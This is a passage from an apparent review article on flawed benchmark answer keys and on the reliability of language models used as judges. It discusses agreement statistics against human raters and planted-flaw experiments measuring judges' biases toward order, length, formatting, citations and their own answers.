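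Requiring several failures further raises the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that pass the filter. AutoSciBench looks for tasks that the solver fails all three times. If the attempts were independent, a question with a wrong key that the solver fails 90% of the time would have a 73% chance of passing (0.9³), and a sound question that the solver gets right 80% of the time would have a 0.8% chance (0.2³). If 5% of the original questions had wrong keys, those questions would make up 83% of the ones that pass. The real share should be lower, because a model that fails a sound question once is more likely to fail it again.

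Kim and colleagues rely on their machine judge to filter out faulty tasks. It also checks the solver's working for shortcuts, such as taking the answer directly from one tool's output, that would make a task test less than its writer intended. The calculation shows how much depends on this judge, which was the same model as the writer and the solver.

Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, is an example of filtering by failure, although people wrote its questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers rejected any question that a model could answer. The Decoder reports that they put 70,000 questions to leading models and that 13,000 were too difficult for the models. Experts then refined and reviewed those 13,000.

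Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. It never got the accepted answer on 98 of them. Physics PhD students then reviewed those failures and decided whether the question or its reference answer was flawed, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the model was wrong. They did the same for failures on three tests that draw on existing exercises and exams, though two of these allowed only one attempt:

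| Test | Failures reviewed | Flawed question or key | Grader's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |

When the model repeatedly failed a question on Humanity's Last Exam, the cause was more than ten times as likely to be a flaw in the question as an error by the model. Students found flaws in 86 of the 202 physics questions and didn't review the ones the model had passed, so at least 43% must be flawed. In one of the simpler cases, the question asks for (1 − cos α) / (1 − cos β), which can never be negative, but the stored answer was −√2 because the question's writer had made an arithmetic mistake in the last step.

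On PRISM-Physics and PHYBench, most failures came from rule-based graders that did not recognise equivalent answers. One gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18. A search for difficult questions would also collect these misgraded ones.

When two reviewers judged the same failure, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third review settled the rest. Both saw a preliminary review by an AI system, which could have influenced them in the same direction. On Humanity's Last Exam, 13 of the disagreements were about whether the question or the model was at fault. Even if all 13 counted against the model, it would be responsible for at most 21 of the 98 failures.

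The same pattern appears in chemistry and biology. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the exam's answers in these fields were likely wrong.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 answer keys without seeing how the twelve tested models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. Objections stood for at least 55% of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 13% of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and at most 10% of a random 60 that all twelve had solved. An AI auditor might share the models' misconceptions, so the 55% figure could be too high.

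Removing all 125 disputed questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points but changed the relative ranking of only two models, which had been tied. Flawed questions may therefore distort a test's scores more than its rankings, at least when they are a small part of the test. They make up a large part of a test that contains only questions models answered wrongly.

Experts reached similar conclusions when they reviewed the 20 hardest and 20 easiest questions in *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, in one shuffled list without knowing which ones the models had failed. For many of the questions that nearly all models failed, they attributed the failures to unclear phrases such as "least important", or to several defensible answers, rather than to the knowledge required.

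Models sometimes fail questions that are not faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions, rechecked those that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were difficult, depended on an image or referred to other questions that the models could not see.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind applied a milder filter to easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that people find straightforward but leading models sometimes get wrong. Each starting question had to test a single skill and cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each. It also had to meet three review criteria: the task is simple to explain, people can solve it without special knowledge, and a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The process produced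 321 starting questions. The finished test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, or 544 in total.

These criteria help ensure that a question is not hard because it requires obscure knowledge. They are less useful for catching a wrong answer key, because a model's supposed failure looks most absurd when its answer was right.

Requiring at least one error in 20 attempts is a much weaker condition than requiring failure every time. If each attempt at a sound question has a 97% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the question has a 46% chance of passing the filter. A question with a wrong answer key would almost certainly pass. An error rate of 5% among the drafts would therefore rise to only about 10% among the questions that pass.

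The five best models matched the answer key on 96% to 98% of questions in a single try, so the key can be wrong on little more than 2% of them unless the models often give the same wrong answers.

Even so few errors could matter for the main finding, that models are less reliable than their accuracy suggests. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a group. The best five models averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Ten wrong answer keys in ten different groups would lower a model's score by about 7 points, nearly all of the best model's shortfall from 100%. Wrong keys could not explain why another model scored only 18.6%, since all the models were graded against the same keys.

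Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and some of these questions may be ambiguous. One asks how many coffee mugs "in the forefront" of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the answer could depend on where the forefront ends.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is also running a contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that leading models fail. The entries will need careful checking, because the easiest way to make a model appear to fail is to give a question a wrong answer key.

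### When the experts' answers are wrong

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. They asked the specialists for the hardest problems they could think of, but did not discard those that models could solve. They also added numerical values to the problems so that a grader could compare numbers instead of relying on a language model to judge whether two formulas were equivalent.

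GPT-6 Astra, with access to the internet, solved 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the corrected answers all agreed with Astra's. An automated analysis later found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and the answer key now allows for the conventions the models had chosen.

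In the one remaining failure, the problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The intended solution relies on some play on the terms in the question, so this failure isn't a clear example of bad physics either. Without internet access, however, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible.

An expert's solution is therefore an imperfect standard for checking a machine's. But the rechecking in TheoPhysEval began with apparent errors by Astra, so it would have missed any mistake that Astra and a specialist both made, for example by relying on the same published formula.

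Reviewers of existing questions also miss faulty ones. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, an expert checked questions flagged by statistical warning signs and found 16 invalid ones that had been missed in an earlier revision.

A model's objection can also be wrong. A widely shared post in November 2026 listed 872 supposed major errors that Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many were the model's own errors, based on an astrophysicist's review of a few of them. For example, the model flagged one paper's claim that its simulations matched observations, but the claim, though perhaps generous, had evidence behind it. TheoPhysEval's corrections had a firmer basis because its problems had definite answers and specialists confirmed them all.

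### What reviewers miss when they check one question at a time

Correct questions can still make a poor test if they are too similar or leave out part of the subject. Reviewers who see one question at a time may be unable to notice this.

Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested whether experts could distinguish human-written from machine-written problems in game theory. They collected problems from courses at five US universities and had GPT-5 write others. Some of GPT-5's problems came from a short prompt like one a busy instructor might use, and others from a long prompt that warned it that an expert would try to identify its work. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote all the problems in the same style, so that the wording would not reveal the source, and wrote all the solutions.

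The evaluators were 35 economics PhD students and 32 undergraduates who had taken a game theory course. Each classified 40 problems and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. They were right 50.9% of the time on average, about the same as guessing.

The two sets nevertheless differed. To test this, the researchers pooled all 2,680 classifications, shuffled the true labels at random thousands of times, and counted how often the evaluators' choices fitted the shuffled labels at least as well as the real ones. This happened 1.4% of the time, which is surprisingly low, since 2,680 guesses made by coin toss would be right at least 50.9% of the time in about 18% of cases.

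Other results show more clearly that human-written and machine-made problems differ. Evaluators who saw the solutions and were at least moderately confident identified the source correctly 53.4% of the time. Those who saw only the problems showed no sign of being able to tell them apart. Simple statistical classifiers using nine measurable features correctly identified the source of 67% to 70% of the problems. The most useful feature was the ratio of solution length to problem length. Human-written problems tended to need more reasoning for each sentence of set-up.

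A tendency toward long set-ups and short solutions can't be detected from any single problem, because people also write some problems like that. A reviewer could approve every machine-written problem, and the resulting exam would still require less reasoning than a human-written one of the same length. A model's score on it might overstate how well the model would do on an ordinary exam.

Reviewers can miss a lack of variety in the same way. Suppose all 20 questions in an exam involve finding the equilibrium of a game between two firms. Each may be a good question, but together they barely test knowledge of auctions, bargaining or repeated games. Golub and colleagues showed that GPT-5's problems differed as a set from the professors', but not that they were less varied. An evaluator looking for narrowness also has to compare whole sets, for instance by counting the topics and methods each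 covers.

Difficulty statistics may not reveal differences in what exams cover. Golub and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Isley and colleagues in which AI-generated exams were statistically equivalent to expert-written ones under item response theory, but two exams can have equally difficult and discriminating questions and still cover different parts of a subject.

The systems that write questions do little to ensure variety. AutoBencher's final questions cover a single topic, and Li and colleagues leave diversity and coverage for future work. AutoSciBench shows the writer its earlier concepts to discourage repetition, but this does not ensure that the tasks cover a field.

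### Comparing the methods of checking

Test makers have five main ways to check an item, and each misses something different:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program | Mistakes in calculation | A program that solves a different problem from the one in the question | Very low once the program exists |
| Proof checking | Invalid steps in a formal proof | A formal statement that doesn't match the question | Low to run, but writing the proof can be hard |
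| Source documents | Invented facts | Errors in the source, and answers that don't fit the question | Low |
| Independent solvers | Keys that capable models reject | Mistakes that the solvers share with the key | A few dollars per model for a research problem |
| Expert review | Ambiguity, missing assumptions and unimportant questions | Subtle errors, and narrow variety across the set | Up to a day or more for a research problem |

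A question can have a correct answer and still not be useful. One of AutoBencher's mathematics questions asks for the probability of picking an odd number from a set of odd numbers, then an even number from a set of even numbers. The program correctly computed the answer as 1.0, but the question hardly tests knowledge of probability.

Independent solvers are attractive because they are cheap. Astra's attempts at TheoPhysEval's problems cost an average of $2.33 each, whereas one of the specialists took about a day to solve a single problem by adapting an earlier calculation. But when several models reject an answer key, their agreement is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because models can make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose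 the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers paired answers from different questions at random.

The accuracy of such a consensus varies. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared twelve models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) is more cautious, because models may share gaps in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. It reports a hand check of three suspect science questions, which found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

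Adding more models doesn't solve this problem if they all make the same mistake. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on unsolved research questions, so it has no answer keys. It warns that agreement among evaluators does not show how often they are wrong, and recommends supporting a result with formal proofs, constructions that a program can run, or calculations that someone else has reproduced.

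Using solvers to decide which questions experts should review saves most of the experts' time. But if experts see only the disputed questions, they will never find a wrong answer key that matches the models' answers. *From Small to Large* included a random sample of questions that every model had solved, which makes it possible to estimate how common such errors are. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 60 sampled questions contain no errors, the true error rate among all the questions that every model solved could still be nearly 5%.

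## Studies that compare machine judges with human raters

Researchers usually test whether a machine can judge open-ended answers by having it and people judge the same answers, then calculating how often the machine agrees with the people. They also measure how often people agree with one another. A machine that agrees with people 75% of the time is doing badly if people agree with one another 95% of the time, but well if they agree only 70% of the time.

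### Where the 80% figure comes from

Evaluators often justify machine judging by pointing out that language models agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. The figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who had six chatbots answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench in 2023. Each question has a follow-up, such as rewriting a travel post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. If GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, the researchers counted a tie. For the opening questions, agreement was:

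| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

Excluding ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, probably including most of the close ones.

Agreement also rose with the difference between the chatbots, from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the least evenly matched. One of the six was LLaMA-13B, a model with no training in conversation, whose answers were often easy to reject. An evaluator who compares two similar models can therefore expect agreement nearer 70%, even when ties are excluded.

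### When people are inconsistent

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with one another. This can happen even if the machine's judgment is no better than the majority's. Suppose each person makes the majority's choice 90% of the time and departs from it at random otherwise. Two people then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while a machine that always makes the majority's choice agrees with each person 90% of the time. On the same assumptions, the MT-Bench figures would mean that GPT-4 made the majority's choice about 94% of the time, and a typical person about 89%.

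The main argument for using machine judges where human raters are inconsistent is that a single machine verdict may be closer to the raters' shared view than a single person's verdict. This may be the case if the raters disagree because they get tired or misread things.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared a machine judge with human experts on business advice. The study had 47 professionals write 413 problems from cases they had worked on in Europe. Six language models answered the problems, and two of the professionals graded each answer. They ranked the answers, scored them on a five-part rubric and checked them against a list of requirements, which took more than 4,000 hours in total. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a language model, then graded the answers in the same three ways.

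The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.34 between two experts' preference rankings and 0.47 between the judge's ranking and an individual expert's. Ignoring ties, this means two experts put a pair of answers in the same order 67% of the time, and the judge and an expert did so about 74% of the time.

The judge also ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but it exaggerated the differences between them:

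| Model | Experts' average rubric score (1 to 5) | Judge's average rubric score | Requirements met, according to experts | Requirements met, according to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
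| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

Arnal and colleagues attribute the judge's higher correlation to this exaggeration, and reject the idea that the judge represents the average expert better than a single expert does. But tau depends only on order, which stretching a scale doesn't change. It seems more likely that the judge's scores varied less at random. Or the judge may have put the six models in much the same order on every task, which would match the experts fairly well without much attention to the particular answers. Comparing the judge with a fixed ranking of the six models would help separate these explanations.

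The exaggeration matters more for a test with a pass mark. EuroExec counts a task as solved if an answer meets at least 60% of the requirements and has an average rubric score of at least 3. A judge that is too harsh on weaker models would count fewer of their tasks as solved than the experts would, even if it ranked the models in the same order.

Consistency also helps less when an evaluator averages many verdicts. Suppose a person's scores on a 100-point scale are typically off by 10 points in a random direction, and a machine's are always 5 points too high. The machine is usually closer on a single answer. But over 100 answers, the error in the person's average shrinks to about 1 point, while the machine's average is still 5 points too high.

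### Comparing the machine with a left-out rater

Researchers often compare a machine's verdicts with the majority verdict of several people. If they compare each person with only one other person, the machine has an advantage, because a majority verdict contains less random error than one person's verdict.

For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians marked the answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect, or declined to judge. Nine language models did the same.

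The average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.61 between two physicians. The best machine judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the majority of the ten physicians. For a fairer comparison, the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa was then 0.71, so the machine was about level with a physician, although it had seemed better when compared with the average for pairs of physicians.

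With 200 questions, the plausible range for Gemini's kappa was 0.62 to 0.75, so Gemini could be somewhat worse than a typical physician or slightly better. The other eight judges had kappas between 0.33 and 0.62. Most judges that had also written some of the answers gave their own answers higher ratings than judges from other model families did.

The kappas leave out answers that a rater declined to judge. The typical physician declined 2.7% of the time on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers in the full set, so its output did not show where a physician would have felt unqualified to judge.

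Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with a left-out rater into a formal test. It needs at least three human raters and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each answer, check whether the machine or the left-out rater is closer to the remaining raters. If they are equally close, both get credit.
3. Test statistically whether the machine does as well as the left-out rater, after allowing it a margin because it is cheaper.
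4. Repeat this for every rater. The machine passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the left-out rater gets credit on 85 of 100 answers, the machine gets credit on 80, and the margin is 10 percentage points. The machine's 80% beats the required 75%, but the test also requires enough answers to make luck an unlikely explanation. The margin is larger when the human raters are expensive experts, so a machine can pass while being somewhat worse than they are.

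The test has a more serious weakness when the raters disagree a lot. A left-out rater then matches the others poorly, so the machine can more easily do as well. If all the raters answered at random, a machine that also answered at random could pass, given enough answers. An evaluator therefore needs to check that the raters agree well enough to provide a meaningful standard.

### Similar rankings for different reasons

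A machine judge may rank models much as people do but base its ratings on different qualities of their answers. Han, Shin and colleagues studied this in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), using interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what the speakers meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, judged the interpretations. Four trained people rated a sample of 60, with three rating each interpretation.

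The machine judge and the human raters ranked the same two models lowest, though in opposite order. The raters ranked GPT-5.1 first, whereas the judge ranked it third. The rank correlation was 0.60, but with only five models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 28% of the time. Han and colleagues recommend using a machine judge to eliminate weak models and people to choose among the rest. This is sensible, but one study of five models can't establish that a machine judge reliably identifies the weak ones.

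The individual disagreements are more informative. One speaker said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", which a model interpreted as astonishment. People gave this interpretation an average of 4.9 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said they were astonished. Another speaker said little more than "for math teacher", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this full marks for faithfulness, while people gave it 2.2.

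Different instructions may explain part of the gap. The judge was instructed to penalise information that the text did not support, under its definition of faithfulness, while the human raters used a rubric that rewarded capturing implied meaning. A judge with the same rubric might have agreed with them more, so the study doesn't show that a language model can't recognise a good interpretation.

### Agreement among machines

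Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gives a reason for caution about treating agreement among several machine judges as evidence that a verdict is right, as evaluators sometimes do. In the study, two small language models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Nine people scored the same answers from 0 to 100.

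| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LLaMA and Qwen | 0.53 |
| LLaMA and the human average | 0.28 |
| Qwen and the human average | 0.34 |

If the judges shared only the quality that people also recognised, the correlation between them would be about 0.28 × 0.34, or 0.09. The observed correlation was 0.53, so they shared much more than this. Adjusting for the human scores would lower it only to about 0.48.

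The judges could in principle have detected something correct that all nine people missed. But they scored answers higher than the human raters did, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by 10, which suggests that they overrated poor answers. A shared preference for length doesn't explain their agreement, since both judges' scores correlated at most weakly with length.

Repeating the judgments would not have revealed that the models' scores differed from the human scores. LLaMA gave the same score three times in a row for 97% of the answers and Qwen did so for 92%, but LLaMA's scores were further from the human scores.

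These results don't carry over directly to the much stronger judges of 2026. The average correlation between two human raters was 0.967, which is extremely high for a 100-point scale, and Tiwari doesn't describe who the raters were.

Philipp and colleagues found a similar limit with stronger judges. They tried every panel of three, five or seven judges drawn from their seven best. The best panel reached a kappa of 0.695, against 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Its five members each agreed with the physicians' majority between 81% and 88% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the five would have agreed with the physicians about 96% of the time, but no panel did better than Gemini's 88%. The judges must often have been wrong about the same answers, or been right where the physicians' majority was wrong.

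### Judging research proposals

Machine judges do much worse on some tasks where even experts struggle to agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

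To check these preferences, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of two researchers who had assessed the same proposals but had not taken part in that discussion. The rate of agreement depended on how confident the first researcher was:

| First researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
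| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but the preferences that researchers held strongly afterwards were more likely to match their colleagues' preferences. The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 65 comparisons.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best language model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time.

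Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models of the time on general tests of AI agents. Even Fable 5's score is weak evidence of skill, because the top score among 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would average nearly 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which makes pure luck less likely.

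Baig and colleagues found two sources of error. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Hiding that question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs.

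The gap between 60% and 77% applies to proposals on which a researcher had a strong and clear preference. On the full set of proposals, the researchers agreed with one another hardly more often than chance, so a machine could not have matched them reliably either. No one carried out the proposed research, so the test can't show whether the proposals the researchers preferred would have led to better results.

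### What agreement with people cannot show

Agreement measures how often a machine's verdicts match people's, and people can be wrong. If people misjudge 19 of 100 answers, a perfect judge would agree with them on only 81, while a judge that made the same 19 mistakes would agree on all 100. Researchers who measured only agreement would rate the worse judge higher.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates and three language models to judge whether answers to 40 competition-level mathematics problems were right, with the correct verdicts already known. When the raters could see the working, the students were right 81% of the time and the models 85%, with a kappa of 0.50 between them. Letting the models reason before they answered raised their accuracy to 91% but not their agreement with the students, as the kappa fell slightly, to 0.49.

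People and machines may also make the same mistakes because a fluent explanation persuades both. The students were right 84% of the time without the working and did no better with it. In the MT-Bench study, when people's choices differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them its reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some were probably correcting an oversight, while others may have given way to a confident explanation. Human raters should therefore record their verdicts before they see the machine's.

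The value of human agreement as a standard also depends on the raters' expertise. MT-Bench covers writing, mathematics, coding and several other fields, and a graduate student rating answers outside their own field may miss errors. For EuroExec, which is about executive decisions, Arnal and colleagues selected experts through interviews and work-history checks. But they based the pay on early-career salaries, so the experts were not necessarily senior executives. A machine judge that agrees with such raters could still disagree with more experienced ones.

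Finally, people may disagree because they want different things. If ten raters compare two replies to a seriously ill patient who asks about the chances of recovery, six might prefer the reply that states the odds plainly and four the gentler one. A machine that chooses the plain reply matches the majority, but its single verdict doesn't show that four of the ten preferred the other. Adding more raters would make it clearer which reply most people prefer, but it wouldn't mean the minority was wrong.

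Asking the same people again later can help distinguish such differences from carelessness. If the same four still prefer the gentler reply, their preference is probably stable, whereas careless raters would often change their answers. EuroExec gives some indirect evidence of stable preferences. Experts' preference rankings correlated with the rankings implied by their own rubric scores at a tau of 0.77, but with other experts' preference rankings at only 0.34. The first figure may be high partly because each expert made both judgments in the same sitting.

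Baig and colleagues read transcripts of the researchers' discussions and found two kinds of disagreement. Sometimes one researcher had misread a proposal, which a second look could fix. In other cases, the researchers disagreed about how well a technique would work. An evaluator who keeps the individual ratings can report such a split alongside the majority verdict and check whether the machine is uncertain about the same answers that divide people.

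## Experiments with known answers and planted flaws

Agreement studies compare a machine judge with people, who may be wrong themselves. Two kinds of experiment largely avoid this problem. In one, researchers give the judge answers they already know to be correct or incorrect. In the other, they change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and check whether it does.

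### How the experiments work

JudgeBench has 620 pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, with the objectively correct answer in each pair labelled. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of eight small judges on it. The best chose the correct answer 68% of the time, while four scored between 45% and 52%, about the same as random guessing.

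A test with known answers shows how often a judge is wrong, but not what misled it. An agreement study can't show the cause either. If a judge tends to choose longer answers, the length itself may have swayed it, or the longer answers may have been more complete. To find out, researchers can lengthen an answer without improving it. If the judge then switches to that answer, the length caused the switch.

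Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used this method to build JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 kinds of planted flaw. They started with pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer, so human opinion still plays a part. For seven of the flaws, a language model rewrote both answers, for example adding citations to the worse one and removing them from the better one. For others, the researchers swapped the order or told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong:

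| Judge | Length | Citations | Confident tone | Formatting | Claimed majority | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 28% | 35% | 41% | 44% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 11% | 12% | 18% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 3% | 6% | 22% | 20% | 10% |

Across all the flaws, the 18 judges lost between 10% and 42% of their correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the smallest share, and Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, lost the largest.

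These percentages overstate how much accuracy the best judges lost, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

The test by Zhou and colleagues may have left out some of the most misleading pairs. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the answer the human had originally chosen, to discard rewrites that had changed which answer was better. This probably also removed pairs where the planted flaw had led Gemini to pick the worse answer.

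### Order

If a judge picks a different answer when the order of the answers changes, at least one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Researchers can therefore detect this error without knowing which answer is better.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. The summaries were about the same length, and the judges could not declare a tie. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts changed with the order of the summaries.

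The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1's order-driven verdicts favoured the first summary by 52 to 1 when the article came first, and the second summary by 3.6 to 1 when the article came last. A judge that prefers the first answer in one prompt therefore may not do so in another.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four older families of open models reversed 55% of their verdicts. Random inconsistency can't explain that rate. If a judge picks answer A with probability p each time, regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The judge from Google's Gemma 2 family reversed 79% of its verdicts, so it must often have chosen by position.

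Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Sadman Kabir Soumik, 2026) found almost no effect of order. Soumik showed five judges pairs of identical answers and let them declare a tie. No judge favored one position over the other by more than four percentage points. These results are compatible, because a judge that can declare a tie between identical answers doesn't have to choose by position. Order seems to matter most when a judge must choose between answers of similar quality.

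### Length

Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of the summaries, the judges chose the longer one in 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had each model revise its summary until a program confirmed that it was close to a set length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, but the average difference was about one word.

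Shortening a summary can also remove content, so Soumik tested padding directly. A language model expanded 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, so a fair judge should have called each pair a tie. Llama 3.3 chose the padded answer 44 percentage points more often than the original, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 points. GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer 12 points more often. With only 50 pairs, that 12-point difference could be due to chance.

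However, a judge can't ignore length. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, the five judges correctly chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that medical answers twice as long as others ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight. But they compared answers as the models had written them, so the longer ones may have ranked higher partly because they were better.

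### Formatting, citations and confident tone

The largest effect in Soumik's study came from formatting. He compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple way to add headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges chose the Markdown version 40 to 76 percentage points more often, and GPT-4o chose it 10 points more often. Because readers might reasonably find formatted text clearer, two people also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, whereas those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The gap is large, but two people are too few to establish what readers in general prefer.

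Invented citations can mislead even recent AI judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions with known answers from TruthfulQA and had a language model add false references to the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 79% of the time, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 71% and Google's Gemma 4 51%. In a second test, where the wrong answers instead sounded certain and the right ones hesitant, the three judges were right 99%, 92% and 93% of the time.

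The citations probably caused most of Claude's errors in the first test, since both tests drew on the same set of questions and Claude was almost always right in the second. Some of the errors in the first test could still be on questions that the judges would have got wrong anyway.

### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or it may write the best answers. To separate these explanations, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers defined self-preference as

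average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

The average ranks, where 1 is best, work out as follows:

| Author of the answers | Rank from itself | Rank from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
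| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
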